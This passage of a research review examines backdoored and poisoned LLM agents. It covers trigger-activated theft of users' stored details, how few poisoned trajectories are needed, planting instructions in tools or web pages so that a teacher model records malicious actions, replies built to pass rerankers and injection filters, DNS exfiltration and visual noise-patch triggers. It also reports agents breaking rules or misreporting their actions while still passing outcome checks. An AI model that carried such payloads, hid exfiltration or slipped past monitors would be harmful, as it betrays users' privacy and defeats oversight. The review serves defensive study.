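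The attack success rate (ASR) counts a trial as a success if the agent calls the memory tool and then sends a request to the attacker's address, whether or not the attacker can decode the data in that request. Zhang and Pei give no score for the answers to triggered questions. The backdoored models lost less than 1% of their original scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, but this measures ordinary chat without the trigger. It is plausible that users still get a good answer during the theft, because the training samples pair each theft with a helpful reply, but the evidence is a handful of printed examples.

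### What further turns add

A single request can steal only what the memory already holds. To get more, the attacker's server replies with useful text on the user's topic that also prompts the agent to ask for missing details. The text contains more trigger words, which the agent repeats in its answer. These words stay in the conversation, so the backdoor can activate again even if the user's next message contains none of them.

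Many search systems filter their results. A reranker sorts them by relevance and passes on only the best few, and a second filter may check for hidden instructions. Zhang and Pei tested three kinds of reply against seven rerankers and two hidden-instruction filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard.

| Reply from the attacker's server | Reaches the top five results | Also passes NeMo Guardrails | Also passes LLM Guard |
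|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information only | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| The same, plus a direct request for personal details | 66.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| The same, plus a hint, such as a remark that connections vary by provider and region | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

A separate model, trained to satisfy the rerankers, wrote the replies with hints. These replies did about as well against an eighth reranker not used in the training (89.7%). But the filters inspect only the text that comes back, after the user's data has already left, so even blocking every reply would prevent only the follow-up questions.

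GPT-5 played the user in the researchers' sample conversations, but Zhang and Pei calculated the overall effect of longer conversations instead of measuring it. They assume a profile of ten details and a gain of two for each successful turn. If $d$ is the probability that the server's reply gets through and $c$ the probability that the user stays engaged and the trigger persists, their formula for $T$ turns is

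$$\mathbb{E}[\text{details leaked}] \approx \min\left(2\sum_{t=1}^{T} p^{\,t},\; 10\right), \qquad p = c\cdot \mathrm{ASR}\cdot d.$$

They report about 7.8 details after five turns for a fully cooperative user ($c = 1$), which they describe as an upper bound, and about 2.6 for $c = 0.5$. These figures do not follow from the formula, which gives about 5.2 and 1.3 with an ASR of 97.0% and $d$ at 81.2%. Treating the five turns as independent gives a figure close to 7.8. Longer conversations give the attacker more opportunities, but how much real users would reveal is unknown.

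### One conversation, three records

Suppose someone asks the assistant what to watch for when a parent starts taking a dementia medicine. The table follows one of Zhang and Pei's examples. The outcome checker is a program that compares the final answer with a reference.

| What the agent does | On the user's screen | What the outcome checker receives | In a full action log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the stored profile | Perhaps a note that the assistant is checking its memory | Nothing | The memory call and the name, email address and city it returned |
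| Searches for side effects | Perhaps a note that a search is running | Nothing | The search terms and the results |
| Contacts the attacker's server in the same step | At most a shortened web address | Nothing | The full address, with an unfamiliar host and a long unreadable string |
| Answers the question | Sound advice | Sound advice, which it marks as correct | The same advice |

Because the final answer is correct, the user has no reason to complain and the checker gives full marks. The theft appears only in the log, where it is easy to overlook because assistants often consult their memory and the request to the attacker's server resembles a search. Zhang and Pei advise operators to look for the suspicious sequence, a memory call followed by a request to an unknown host. Operators also need complete logs, but agent interfaces usually shorten web addresses, and even detailed logs often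 leave out the full contents of a request.

### What outcome scores reveal

If the test includes the trigger, an outcome check can expose a backdoor whose payload changes something the check measures, for example by deleting a file, adding an order to the shop's database or reducing the agent's general ability. The check cannot detect an action that only reads data and sends a copy elsewhere, such as stealing a customer's address on τ-bench.

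Even models without known backdoors can break rules or misreport their actions while reaching the correct outcome. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used GPT-5 to review complete τ-bench transcripts from three such models: GPT-5 itself, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3. GPT-5 checked, for example, whether the agent had followed the company's rules, reported data accurately and done what it claimed. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27 to 78% of the attempts that τ-bench counted as successes contained a violation. When the researchers rejected those attempts, no model succeeded in all four of its attempts on more than 24% of tasks. The violations vary in seriousness and include unanswered questions, and GPT-5 was judging its own work as well as that of the other models.

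If clean agents break rules this often, finding a broken rule in an agent's actions is poor evidence of a backdoor. Narrower checks are more useful. For example, all three models had perfect scores for protecting personal data, so an agent that began to expose it would stand out.

Leaks can also occur without an attacker. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Al Mallah and Badu-Marfo, 2026) studied groups of cooperating agents, which pass data through messages, shared memory and tool calls. In 41.7% of 4,979 recorded runs, the final output passed a privacy check even though sensitive data had leaked through one of these internal channels.

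### What permission limits and logs would catch

The theft requires a request that leaves the user's system, and a defender can block or record that request without knowing the trigger. Current permissions are often too coarse for this, because a user who approves web search also approves every address the agent may later contact and everything it may put in the request.

Zhang and Pei propose several stricter rules but have not tested them. A list of approved hosts would block the attacker's server, but it would also prevent a general assistant from searching the web freely. Another rule would require special permission before an agent that has read private memory can contact an outside server. This would stop the attack in their experiment but interrupt legitimate tasks, such as a search for care homes near the user's address. A third rule would flag long unreadable strings in web addresses,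 but many legitimate sites use such strings, and an attacker could avoid them by putting the user's city and insurer in an ordinary search query.

Some related defences have been tested. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs. It caught every hidden upload that backdoored agents performed alongside ordinary coding work, and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls, which would be 173 false alarms a day for an agent that makes 10,000 legitimate calls daily. All the uploads used the same command, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence that the monitor would catch other payloads.

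*AgentBouncer* (2026) restricts system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or a network connection. In 340 attacks against coding agents, this lowered the success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. The attacks included malicious tools, so the figure does not measure backdoored models. But such a restriction applies whether a bad instruction comes from a tool or from the model's own weights.

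A log also has to cover every channel through which data can leave the system. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) presents a backdoored agent that hides stolen data in DNS lookups, the queries a computer sends to find a website's numerical address. A log of web requests alone would miss them. The paper recommends checking tool calls before they run, giving the agent as few tools as possible and keeping secrets out of its environment. The last measure works for passwords, but less well for a memory of the user's details, which the agent has to read to use.

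None of these measures would catch the biased choice of translator. Translate_v3 is an approved service, the text has to go to some translator, and every line in the log looks normal. An operator could detect the bias only by counting the agent's choices over many tasks and comparing them with how often an unbiased agent chooses each service.

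## How few poisoned trajectories are enough

An attacker who supplies poisoned trajectories to a developer has to use them sparingly, because each one adds to the chance of discovery. To find the smallest number that still plants a backdoor, Boisvert and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of a customer-service agent and a web-browsing agent, and lowered the amount until the attack stopped working.

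### A shop agent and a browsing agent

The first agent works in the retail half of τ-bench. To collect clean data, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B attempt 500 training tasks ten times each while GPT-4o played the customer. They kept only successful attempts, which left 4,000 trajectories, and fine-tuned smaller Qwen2.5 models on them.

In each poisoned trajectory, the customer record that a tool returns has an added field containing a paragraph of privacy boilerplate, which is the trigger. Immediately after reading it, the recorded agent calls another tool that sends the customer's details to an outside address. It then completes the customer's request.

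The second agent browses WebArena's self-hosted websites. Its training data is NNetNav-WA, about 45,000 observation-action pairs that other agents recorded while exploring the sites. Each observation is the page's accessibility tree, a text outline of the kind that screen readers use. Boisvert and colleagues copied randomly chosen pairs, leaving the originals in the dataset. In each copy, they inserted text that a human visitor would not see and replaced the recorded action with a call that sends the user's goal to a remote server.

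The training data therefore pairs the same page with two different actions, and only the inserted text accounts for the difference, which makes the trigger easy for the model to identify. The payload may also be easier to learn than most, because the researchers had to add calls to outside services to the browsing agent's list of actions. The original recordings presumably contain no such calls, so the model had no ordinary use of the action to confuse with the malicious one.

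### From almost never to almost always

Boisvert and colleagues tested the shop agent on 115 new tasks, running each three times, and the browsing agent on 165 tasks, running each twice. The poison rates below are relative to the amount of clean data, which stayed the same.

| Agent | Poisoned samples | Poison rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop (a sample is a trajectory) | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
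| | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| Browsing (a sample is one step) | 225 | 0.5% | Above zero |
| | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

The browsing agent seems to need a smaller percentage of poisoned data but a larger number of poisoned examples. Much of this comes from the unit being counted, because each poisoned trajectory contains one malicious action among several ordinary ones. If the shop trajectories had six actions each, like the keyboard exchange, 100 malicious actions would make up about 0.4% of all actions in the data.

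The jump in the shop is striking, since 20 more trajectories turned a useless backdoor into a reliable one. A sudden change in behaviour does not require a sudden change inside the model, however. Let $p(n)$ be the probability that the agent performs the payload after training on $n$ poisoned trajectories. Training adjusts the log-odds

$$z(n) = \log\frac{p(n)}{1-p(n)},$$

which are about −4.6 at 80 trajectories and 3.5 at 100. A steady rise of 0.4 per trajectory connects these two points and predicts an attack success rate (ASR) of practically zero at 40, as observed. The rate looks flat while the log-odds are strongly negative, shoots up as they pass zero and then flattens again near 100%. If the agent always takes its most probable action, the step is even sharper, because the payload appears only once it overtakes the normal action. Three measurements fit many other curves too, so this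 is a plausible account rather than a confirmed one.

Chance may also have exaggerated the jump. The three runs per task repeated the test without retraining the agent, and the published error margins are what repeated testing alone would produce. Pallakonda and colleagues, who trained agents to perform a hidden upload, found that near such a threshold the outcome depends on the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training data. Four training runs on the same mixture ended with ASRs between 23% and 99.7%, although their final losses differed by less than 0.007. If the training in the shop experiment were repeated, the attack might therefore succeed with 80 trajectories or fail with 100. Muhamed and colleagues showed with their random pairs that the choice of trajectories also matters.

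Boisvert and colleagues write in their ethics statement that poisoning as little as 2% of the data can give an attack success rate of over 80%. This fits the browsing agent better than the shop agent, for which poisoning 2% of the data (80 trajectories) produced a success rate of 1%.

### Larger models

With 200 poisoned trajectories, or 5%, the researchers compared four sizes of Qwen2.5 in the shop.

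| Parameters | ASR | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 47.0% | 33.0% |
| 7 billion | 99.7% | 35.4% |
| 14 billion | 99.7% | 41.3% |
| 32 billion | 99.7% | 52.3% |

The smallest model was the hardest to poison, but the attack success rate on it also reached 99.7% when the poison rate rose to 25%. More capable models did not resist the attack, which is a problem for developers, who would normally choose the largest model they can afford. The table does not show whether a 32-billion-parameter model needs fewer poisoned trajectories than a 7-billion one, because the attack success rate is already near 100% for both. A comparison at 80 trajectories, where the attack barely worked, would have been more informative.

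*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* avoids the ceiling. It pretrained models of three sizes on the same poisoned text, then trained them on clean data to become command-line agents. When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the ASR on Pass@32 was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The attack succeeded more often in larger models, at least up to 4 billion parameters.

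The size comparison by Boisvert and colleagues shows that 200 trajectories can poison models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it covers only one model family, one benchmark, one trigger and one payload. The browsing experiments used both Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, which makes it unlikely that the weakness is limited to Qwen or to the shop. Neither the 100 trajectories in the shop nor the 454 steps in the browser can serve as a safety limit for another agent. The two settings differ in the unit of data, the trigger, the payload and the number of passes through the training data, so the experiments cannot show which of these changed the threshold.

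### Meaningful and random triggers

The choice of trigger alone can greatly change how many poisoned trajectories an attack needs. In the browsing setting, Boisvert and colleagues compared triggers made of ordinary prose about web accessibility with triggers made of random-looking request and session identifiers, each at about 100 and 500 tokens.

| Trigger | ASR at 5% poison | ASR at 25% poison |
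|---|---|---|
| Prose, 100 tokens | 98.2% | About 100% |
| Prose, 500 tokens | 90.9% | About 100% |
| Identifiers, 100 tokens | 8.4% | 59.0% |
| Identifiers, 500 tokens | 0.6% | 67.9% |

The identifiers failed almost completely at a poison rate of 5%, which is roughly 2,270 samples here, or five times the 454 that gave 99.1% in the main experiment. The researchers suggest that random strings are harder to learn because they lack the patterns of natural language. Web pages are also full of identifiers, so one more may not stand out the way a paragraph on accessibility does in the middle of an order page.

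The pretraining study found a difference in the same direction. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a rare string of punctuation marks reached 10.5% on Pass@32 in the 4-billion-parameter agent, compared with 92.7% for the file path. Position may explain part of the gap, because the file path was part of the user's request, while the rare string was in a block of background text next to an unrelated task.

Trigger length had no consistent effect. The shorter prose trigger did better at 5%, but the longer string of identifiers did better at 25%. The 90.9% for long prose is also lower than the 99.1% in the main experiment, which used a fifth of the poison. This is another sign that results vary by several percentage points between setups or training runs.

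### What the poison costs in task success

Boisvert and colleagues' shop results suggest that poisoning slightly reduces performance on ordinary tasks, although they write that poisoned models match clean ones. The 7-billion-parameter model completed 41.7% of tasks after training on clean data, and 35.4%, 36.5% and 39.1% when 5%, 25% and 50% of the data was poisoned. The 3-billion-parameter model completed 36.8% when clean and between 29.6% and 34.5% when poisoned. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so most of these differences could individually be due to chance, but all six poisoned models completed fewer tasks than the clean model of the same size.

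A developer would hardly notice anything wrong, because a model fine-tuned on poisoned data still looks much better than the original. Before fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model completed 22.6% of tasks and the 3-billion-parameter model completed 9.0%.

The browsing results are less clear. With the short random trigger, task success fell from 21.6% to 11.4% as the poison rate rose from 5% to 25%, which Boisvert and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning the association. But with the long random trigger, task success was 19.4% at a 25% poison rate, so a high poison rate does not always reduce success this much. The researchers also state that the backdoors activate only when the trigger is present, but they do not report a false-trigger rate (FTR) to support this.

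The backdoor also worked outside retail. The researchers took agents trained only on retail data and tested them on τ-bench's airline tasks, which have different rules and tools. At 5% poison, the 7-billion-parameter agent leaked data in 82.1% of triggered trials and the 3-billion-parameter agent in 1.0%. At 50% poison, the figures were 98.1% and 54.6%. The larger model had learned to respond to the trigger largely independently of the retail setting. An attacker who poisons recordings for one job may therefore compromise an agent that a developer later uses for a different job.

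### Count against percentage

A poison rate of 2.5% is reassuring if the attack's success depends on the percentage of poisoned trajectories, because a developer who collects ten times as much clean data would force the attacker to supply ten times as much poison. If it depends on the absolute number, the extra clean data gives no protection.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to backdoor a language model without tools. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much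 clean text as the smallest, 250 documents were enough at every size, and 100 were never enough. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

The same held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned samples, the attack success rate hardly changed when they increased the clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000.

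Boisvert and colleagues say that their browsing threshold echoes this result, but their experiments cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned samples from the effect of their percentage. They never varied the amount of clean data within a setting, so every extra poisoned sample raised both. Comparing the two settings does not settle the question either. The browsing data has about 11 times as many clean samples as the shop data, so the browser should have needed about 100 poisoned samples if only the number mattered, and more than 1,100 if only the percentage mattered. The actual threshold lies in between, and it may reflect other differences between the two agents. The similarity between 225 browsing steps and 250 documents of gibberish is probably a coincidence.

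Pallakonda and colleagues ran the missing test on an agent. The trigger for their hidden upload was the year in the system date. In 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181, and counted a backdoor as installed if its ASR was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, whatever the amount of clean data, and success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. They found no steady trend when they grouped the runs by the percentage of examples that were poisoned.

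This is good evidence that the count matters more for this attack, although the clean data varied only fourfold. The threshold also differs between attacks, since 1,000 examples is ten times what the shop agent needed. A year that differs by a digit or two is a much subtler trigger than a paragraph of boilerplate, and the model is smaller than the 7-billion-parameter shop agent. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that chatbots learned to answer triggered harmful requests with "Sure" after only 20 to 50 poisoned samples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000. A one-word payload apparently takes far fewer examples to teach than a tool call with the right arguments.

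### Why clean data may help the attacker

Clean examples can strengthen a backdoor because, as Pallakonda and colleagues found, they keep the payload tied to its trigger. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models performed the upload on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that 2%. An attacker who uses more poisoned examples than clean ones is therefore more likely to get an agent that misbehaves without the trigger, which makes the backdoor easier to notice.

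Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where the backdoor did not appear at all without clean data. In one experiment, 600 training examples gave obsolete bird names in reply to a user called Michael. Models that learn such names can start answering unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B answered Michael this way at most 10% of the time. When the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern bird names and other users, the share rose to 71.9%, while answers to other users stayed mostly normal.

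The explanation they propose is that a poisoned example always contains both the task and the trigger, so a model cannot tell which of them calls for the odd behaviour. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger rule out the task. In their simplified regression model, the strength of the behaviour on an unrelated prompt that contains the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}},$$

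where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ stand for the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, and $c$ is much larger. With the constants that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones raises it to 0.76.

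As $n_c$ grows, the last term vanishes and $L$ approaches $n_p/(n_p + c)$, which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. This matches the experiments on count. But the formula rises gradually with $n_p$, so it does not explain the sudden jump in the shop. Clarke and colleagues did not test agents, and most of their poisoned examples only hint at the behaviour the model later shows, whereas a poisoned trajectory demonstrates the payload.

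Their results still suggest that the clean copies of triggered pages in the browsing data helped the attack, because the two versions of a page match as closely as an attacker could want ($q = 1$). Unrelated data helps less or not at all. When the researchers replaced all the modern bird names with general instructions, the 19th-century answers almost disappeared.

### Where the fixed number stops holding

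Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviour, such as an agent's malicious actions, needs more poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* indicates that it can. The researchers hid 2,500 documents in 100 billion tokens of training data, ten times as many documents as were enough for gibberish, and used the rare string as the trigger. After the 4-billion-parameter model was trained on clean data to act as an agent, it ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. With 20 times as much poison, the figure was 0.8%. The researchers attribute this drop to noise, since they trained only one model at each of these rates.

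The comparison is not quite fair, because Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor right after pretraining, while the agent had gone through several further stages of training. But a backdoor has to survive those stages to affect a working agent, so 250 is not a realistic estimate of how many documents it takes to hijack one through its pretraining text.

Small numbers of poisoned examples are more worrying in fine-tuning data, which is closer to the finished agent. Among the 1.3 million trajectories that Song and colleagues combined, 100 poisoned ones would be less than 0.008%. None of the fine-tuning experiments on agents tested a share nearly that small. In tests by Clarke and colleagues, however, adding clean data did weaken the backdoor once the small batches used in training contained fewer than one poisoned example each on average.

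## Poisoning the websites and tools from which training data is collected

The attackers described so far either trained the model themselves or added finished recordings to a developer's dataset. According to Li and colleagues, research on fine-tuning attacks most often assumes that the attacker can add training data. Boisvert and colleagues tested an attack that works even when a developer tries to prevent this by collecting every recording in-house. In this attack, called environment poisoning, the attacker plants text in a web page or a tool's output, and the developer's own teacher model then produces the malicious recording.

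Suppose the teacher in the keyboard exchange looks up orders through a tracking tool run by an outside company. The company adds a few lines to the tool's output, instructing AI agents to send the customer's details to a certain address before continuing. The teacher sends the details, then finds the right keyboard and completes the exchange. The developer's filter keeps the trajectory because the task succeeded. During fine-tuning, the student learns to send the details after reading those lines, as it would if the attacker had edited the trajectory by hand.

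Boisvert and colleagues write the poisoned observation as

$$o^{\dagger} = (o,\; t,\; j), \qquad \pi_\sigma(o^{\dagger}) = a^{\dagger} \text{ with high probability},$$

where $o$ is the ordinary content, $t$ the trigger, $j$ the injected instruction, $\pi_\sigma$ the teacher and $a^{\dagger}$ the malicious action. The instruction is there to get the action into the recording. In principle, the attacker could later leave it out and activate the student with $t$ alone.

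In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the model trains directly on the planted text. When an attacker instead poisons the websites or tools from which training data is collected, loss masking normally excludes the planted text from the training loss, and the student model learns from what the teacher model did after reading it.

### How NNetNav turns browsing into training data

For the browsing experiment, Boisvert and colleagues followed a collection method that Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *NNetNav*, developed for websites without human demonstrations. Other methods often invent a task first, which may turn out to be impossible on the actual site. NNetNav lets a model explore and works out afterwards what task it could have been doing. Murty and colleagues used the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B in every role:

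1. An explorer receives a description of a plausible user and browses the site without a set task.
2. After each action, a summariser compares the page before and after, and describes what changed.
3. After every fourth action, up to the fortieth, a labeller reads these summaries and writes an instruction that would explain them.
4. A judge compares the instruction with the summaries and gives a score of 0 or 1. A score of 0 ends the episode. A score of 1 saves the trajectory so far, and the explorer continues.
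5. The model then goes back through each saved trajectory and writes a new action for every page, because the explorer was wandering and may not have chosen the best action for the task.

A poisoned trajectory therefore has to pass two models. The labeller must generate a sensible task for a sequence that includes a call to an unfamiliar server, and the judge must classify the sequence as fitting that task. Boisvert and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle for the attacker.

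Some features of the method also help the attacker. The labeller and the judge read summaries of page changes, so they may miss an outbound call that changes nothing on the page. The labeller also writes the task to fit the behaviour, so it can make a strange action part of the task. That would weaken the poison, however, because the student would learn to make the call when a user asks for it. NNetNav also saves several versions of a successful episode, so a malicious action at step 3 can appear in the trajectories saved after 4, 8 and 12 steps.

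Boisvert and colleagues do not mention the rewriting in step 5. If they kept that step, the model had to follow the planted text a second time for the malicious action to reach the dataset. But the rewriting may have helped the attack, because the planted text told the agent to send its goal, and an explorer has no goal until the labeller writes one.

### Results in the shop and the browser

In the shop, the researchers planted an instruction in the output of a tool that appeared to handle compliance logging. In the browser, they hid it in an element on WebArena pages that the teacher model visited. They then fine-tuned a student model on the resulting data and tested it with the same planted text.

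| | Shop (τ-bench) | Browser (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Poisoned share of the whole dataset | 200 of 4,000 trajectories (5%) | 1,242 of 54,000 steps (2.3%) |
| ASR before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| ASR after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.65% |
| Task success before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Task success after fine-tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |

The developer would not have noticed the poisoning from task success, because the shop student did about as well as the same model trained on clean data, which completed 41.7% of tasks. Both datasets contained more poison than the attacker needed when adding recordings directly. The recordings contain the injected instruction, so a guardrail model might detect it, but most of those that Boisvert and colleagues tried did not.

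The experiments show that poisoned trajectories can survive collection, but not how many attempts this takes. Boisvert and colleagues do not report how often the teacher followed the planted text or how many poisoned trajectories the judges rejected. For the shop, they give 5% as both the injection rate and the share of poisoned samples, so either the teacher followed the text every time or they counted only the cases where it did.

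### Whether this is only prompt injection

Boisvert and colleagues raise this objection themselves, because the trigger in their test is the same instruction that fooled the teacher. They answer that the attack success rate (ASR) increased, which suggests the training made this particular injection more dangerous.

However, the researchers compare the poisoned student with the model before fine-tuning, not with a control student trained on clean trajectories. Fine-tuning also teaches a model to write valid actions and to use what it reads on a page, and either skill could make it more likely to carry out an injection. The missing control matters most for the browser, where the original model completed only 0.6% of tasks and may sometimes have tried to follow the planted text but failed to write a valid call. In the shop, the original model could already use the tools to some extent, and an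 increase from 17% to 100% is hard to explain by general competence alone.

Neither experiment shows that a covert trigger works without instructions. To test this, the researchers would have to give the student only the harmless part of the planted text. The browser experiment already included suitable text, because the injected instruction was followed by the same kind of prose about web accessibility that served as the trigger in their direct poisoning experiments.

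The result of such a test is hard to predict. With direct poisoning, the prose alone produced an attack success rate of 99.1%, but nothing else on the page explained the malicious action. In environment poisoning, an explicit instruction appears next to the prose. The student already has some tendency to follow instructions, so it can lower its loss by strengthening that tendency, without learning to respond to the prose. The attacker cannot easily remove the instruction, because the harmless prose alone would not lead the teacher to record the malicious action.

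A developer could accidentally separate a planted instruction from the malicious call it caused by using a cleaning program that deletes suspicious instructions from the recorded pages but keeps the actions. The call would then follow a page where only the harmless part of the planted text remains. An attacker poisoning the dataset directly would create the same example. Deleting the whole trajectory avoids this problem.

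### Getting planted text in front of a teacher

Boisvert and colleagues controlled the environment, so they could place text on the pages their teacher visited. An outside attacker normally cannot edit a developer's private copy of a website, and so needs a live site or an external tool. Murty and colleagues collected more than half of their roughly 10,000 demonstrations from 15 live sites, including Amazon, where outsiders can post reviews, and the code-sharing site GitHub, where they can post comments. But Murty and colleagues did not let their explorers log in or submit content on live sites, which limits what a planted instruction could achieve. A tool is a more efficient target, because the teacher reads its output in every task that requires it.

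An attacker also has to know roughly which websites the teacher will visit. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the public archive Common Crawl and found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. At that rate, 54,000 randomly chosen pages would include less than one page with an injection on average. Few of the injections resembled this attack. Site operators had placed about 81% of them, often to keep AI crawlers away. Of the 15,387 injections from all of the researchers' sources, only 13 tried to extract secrets or hidden prompts.

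These figures are lower bounds, because Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases and could not see text that a site shows only to AI agents. Among the affected pages for which they found a copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection then. Because injections often last this long, an attacker can plant text without knowing when a developer will collect data.

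Hidden attacks are also rare on GitHub, where anyone with an account can write text that agents read. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents*, found 43 in about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments. But the attacks were carefully targeted. More than half were aimed at agents that maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run automated checks, and one in five named the target's real tools or output fields. Someone who wanted to poison a teacher model could similarly tailor an attack by studying a published method of collecting training data.

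Whether an attack works also depends on where the attacker hides the text. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks on five models, one small model carried out 19% of them, but none worked after they removed HTML comments, which browsers don't display. A teacher that reads an accessibility tree, as in NNetNav, would not receive those comments.

Neither survey looked for attempts to poison training data. Such attempts would be hard to recognise, because text meant for a teacher can look the same as text meant for any other agent.

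### Teachers that resist injections

Llama-3.1-70B dates from 2024, and many newer models are harder to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For poisoning, whether the agent takes the action matters more than whether it hides the action in its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of all attempts, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in 1 to 3%.

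The researchers also collected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on every model. The attacks worked 53% of the time on the open-weight Qwen3 VL 235B, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro was the teacher for the dataset of 2,322 web trajectories described in the first section. These scores describe an older generation of models. The competition has since run several more times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a newer model.

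Open-weight models from 2026 still vary widely in how often they follow planted instructions. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 39.5% for Gemma-4-12B and 5.8% for Qwen3.8-27B on AgentDojo, a test with instructions planted in tool outputs. Gemma's rate was 1% on another such test and 53.4% on a third, so a single benchmark is not enough to judge a teacher model.

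A teacher that resists planted text adds less poison to the data. If an attacker needs 100 poisoned trajectories, as in the shop, and the teacher follows the planted text 53% of the time, about 190 encounters with the text are enough. At 2.5%, the attacker needs 4,000 encounters, which equals the size of the entire shop dataset.

The other 3,900 encounters would also work against the attacker, because they show the teacher reading the planted text and ignoring it. Let $c$ be the share of recorded encounters in which the teacher complies and $p$ the probability that the student does. If the encounters are otherwise alike, the average training loss on this decision is

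$$-\,c\log p - (1-c)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = c$. The student therefore learns to comply about as often as the teacher did. By the same reasoning, a student that complies every time, like the one in the shop, probably saw few recordings in which the teacher refused. Real encounters differ, so a student could still learn the particular circumstances in which its teacher gave in.

Some defences deliberately train models on recordings of agents ignoring injections. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) inserts injections into expert trajectories but keeps the correct actions. Dhouib and colleagues train a model that sees an injection to match the predictions of an unmodified copy that doesn't. On AgentDojo, this reduced the attack success rate to about 1% for both Gemma and Qwen. A teacher model that resists injections might produce similar protective data by accident when it browses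 poisoned pages, but neither team tested this.

Average attack success rates can make a resistant teacher look safer than it is, because a poisoner needs only one instruction that works reliably. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, those against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. The participants saw the conversation before the injection and got immediate feedback, advantages a real attacker would lack. An attacker who guesses which teacher a developer uses can test attacks on the public version of that model, but not with the developer's own prompts and harness.

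## Visual triggers in desktop, phone and household agents

Many agents that operate computers and phones read the screen as an image, so an image can also serve as the trigger. The attacker has to make the model recognise that image even though its pixels change with screen size, compression and viewing angle, whereas a trigger phrase reaches a language model as the same sequence of tokens every time.

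### From a plan to a point on the screen

An agent that works from screenshots has to specify where to click or tap. If a user wants a laptop from an online marketplace, for example, the agent plans the next step, "tap the search box", then finds the box in the screenshot and outputs its coordinates. Researchers use the term "visual grounding" for finding the element in the screenshot.

Developers often train grounding separately, on examples that each contain a screenshot $I$, a description $D$ of one element and the coordinates $C$ of that element. Training lowers

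$$-\log P_\theta(C \mid I, D).$$

Some developers then fine-tune the same model on trajectories so that it also learns to plan, which gives an end-to-end agent. Others build a modular agent, in which one model plans and another does the grounding. With $T$ for the task, $H$ for the earlier steps and $A$ for the type of action, such as a click,

$$(A, D) = \text{planner}(T, I, H), \qquad C = \text{grounder}(I, D).$$

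In both designs, every click depends on grounding. An attacker who corrupts it can make the agent click in the wrong place on any task, even when the agent plans correctly. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's tasks or poison any trajectories.

### A noise patch that attracts clicks

In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked grounding in this way. They pasted a 20-by-20-pixel patch of random noise at a random place in a screenshot and changed the correct coordinates to those of the patch, but left the description unchanged. The patch therefore appeared with descriptions of all kinds of elements, and the model could lower its loss by ignoring the description whenever the patch was present.

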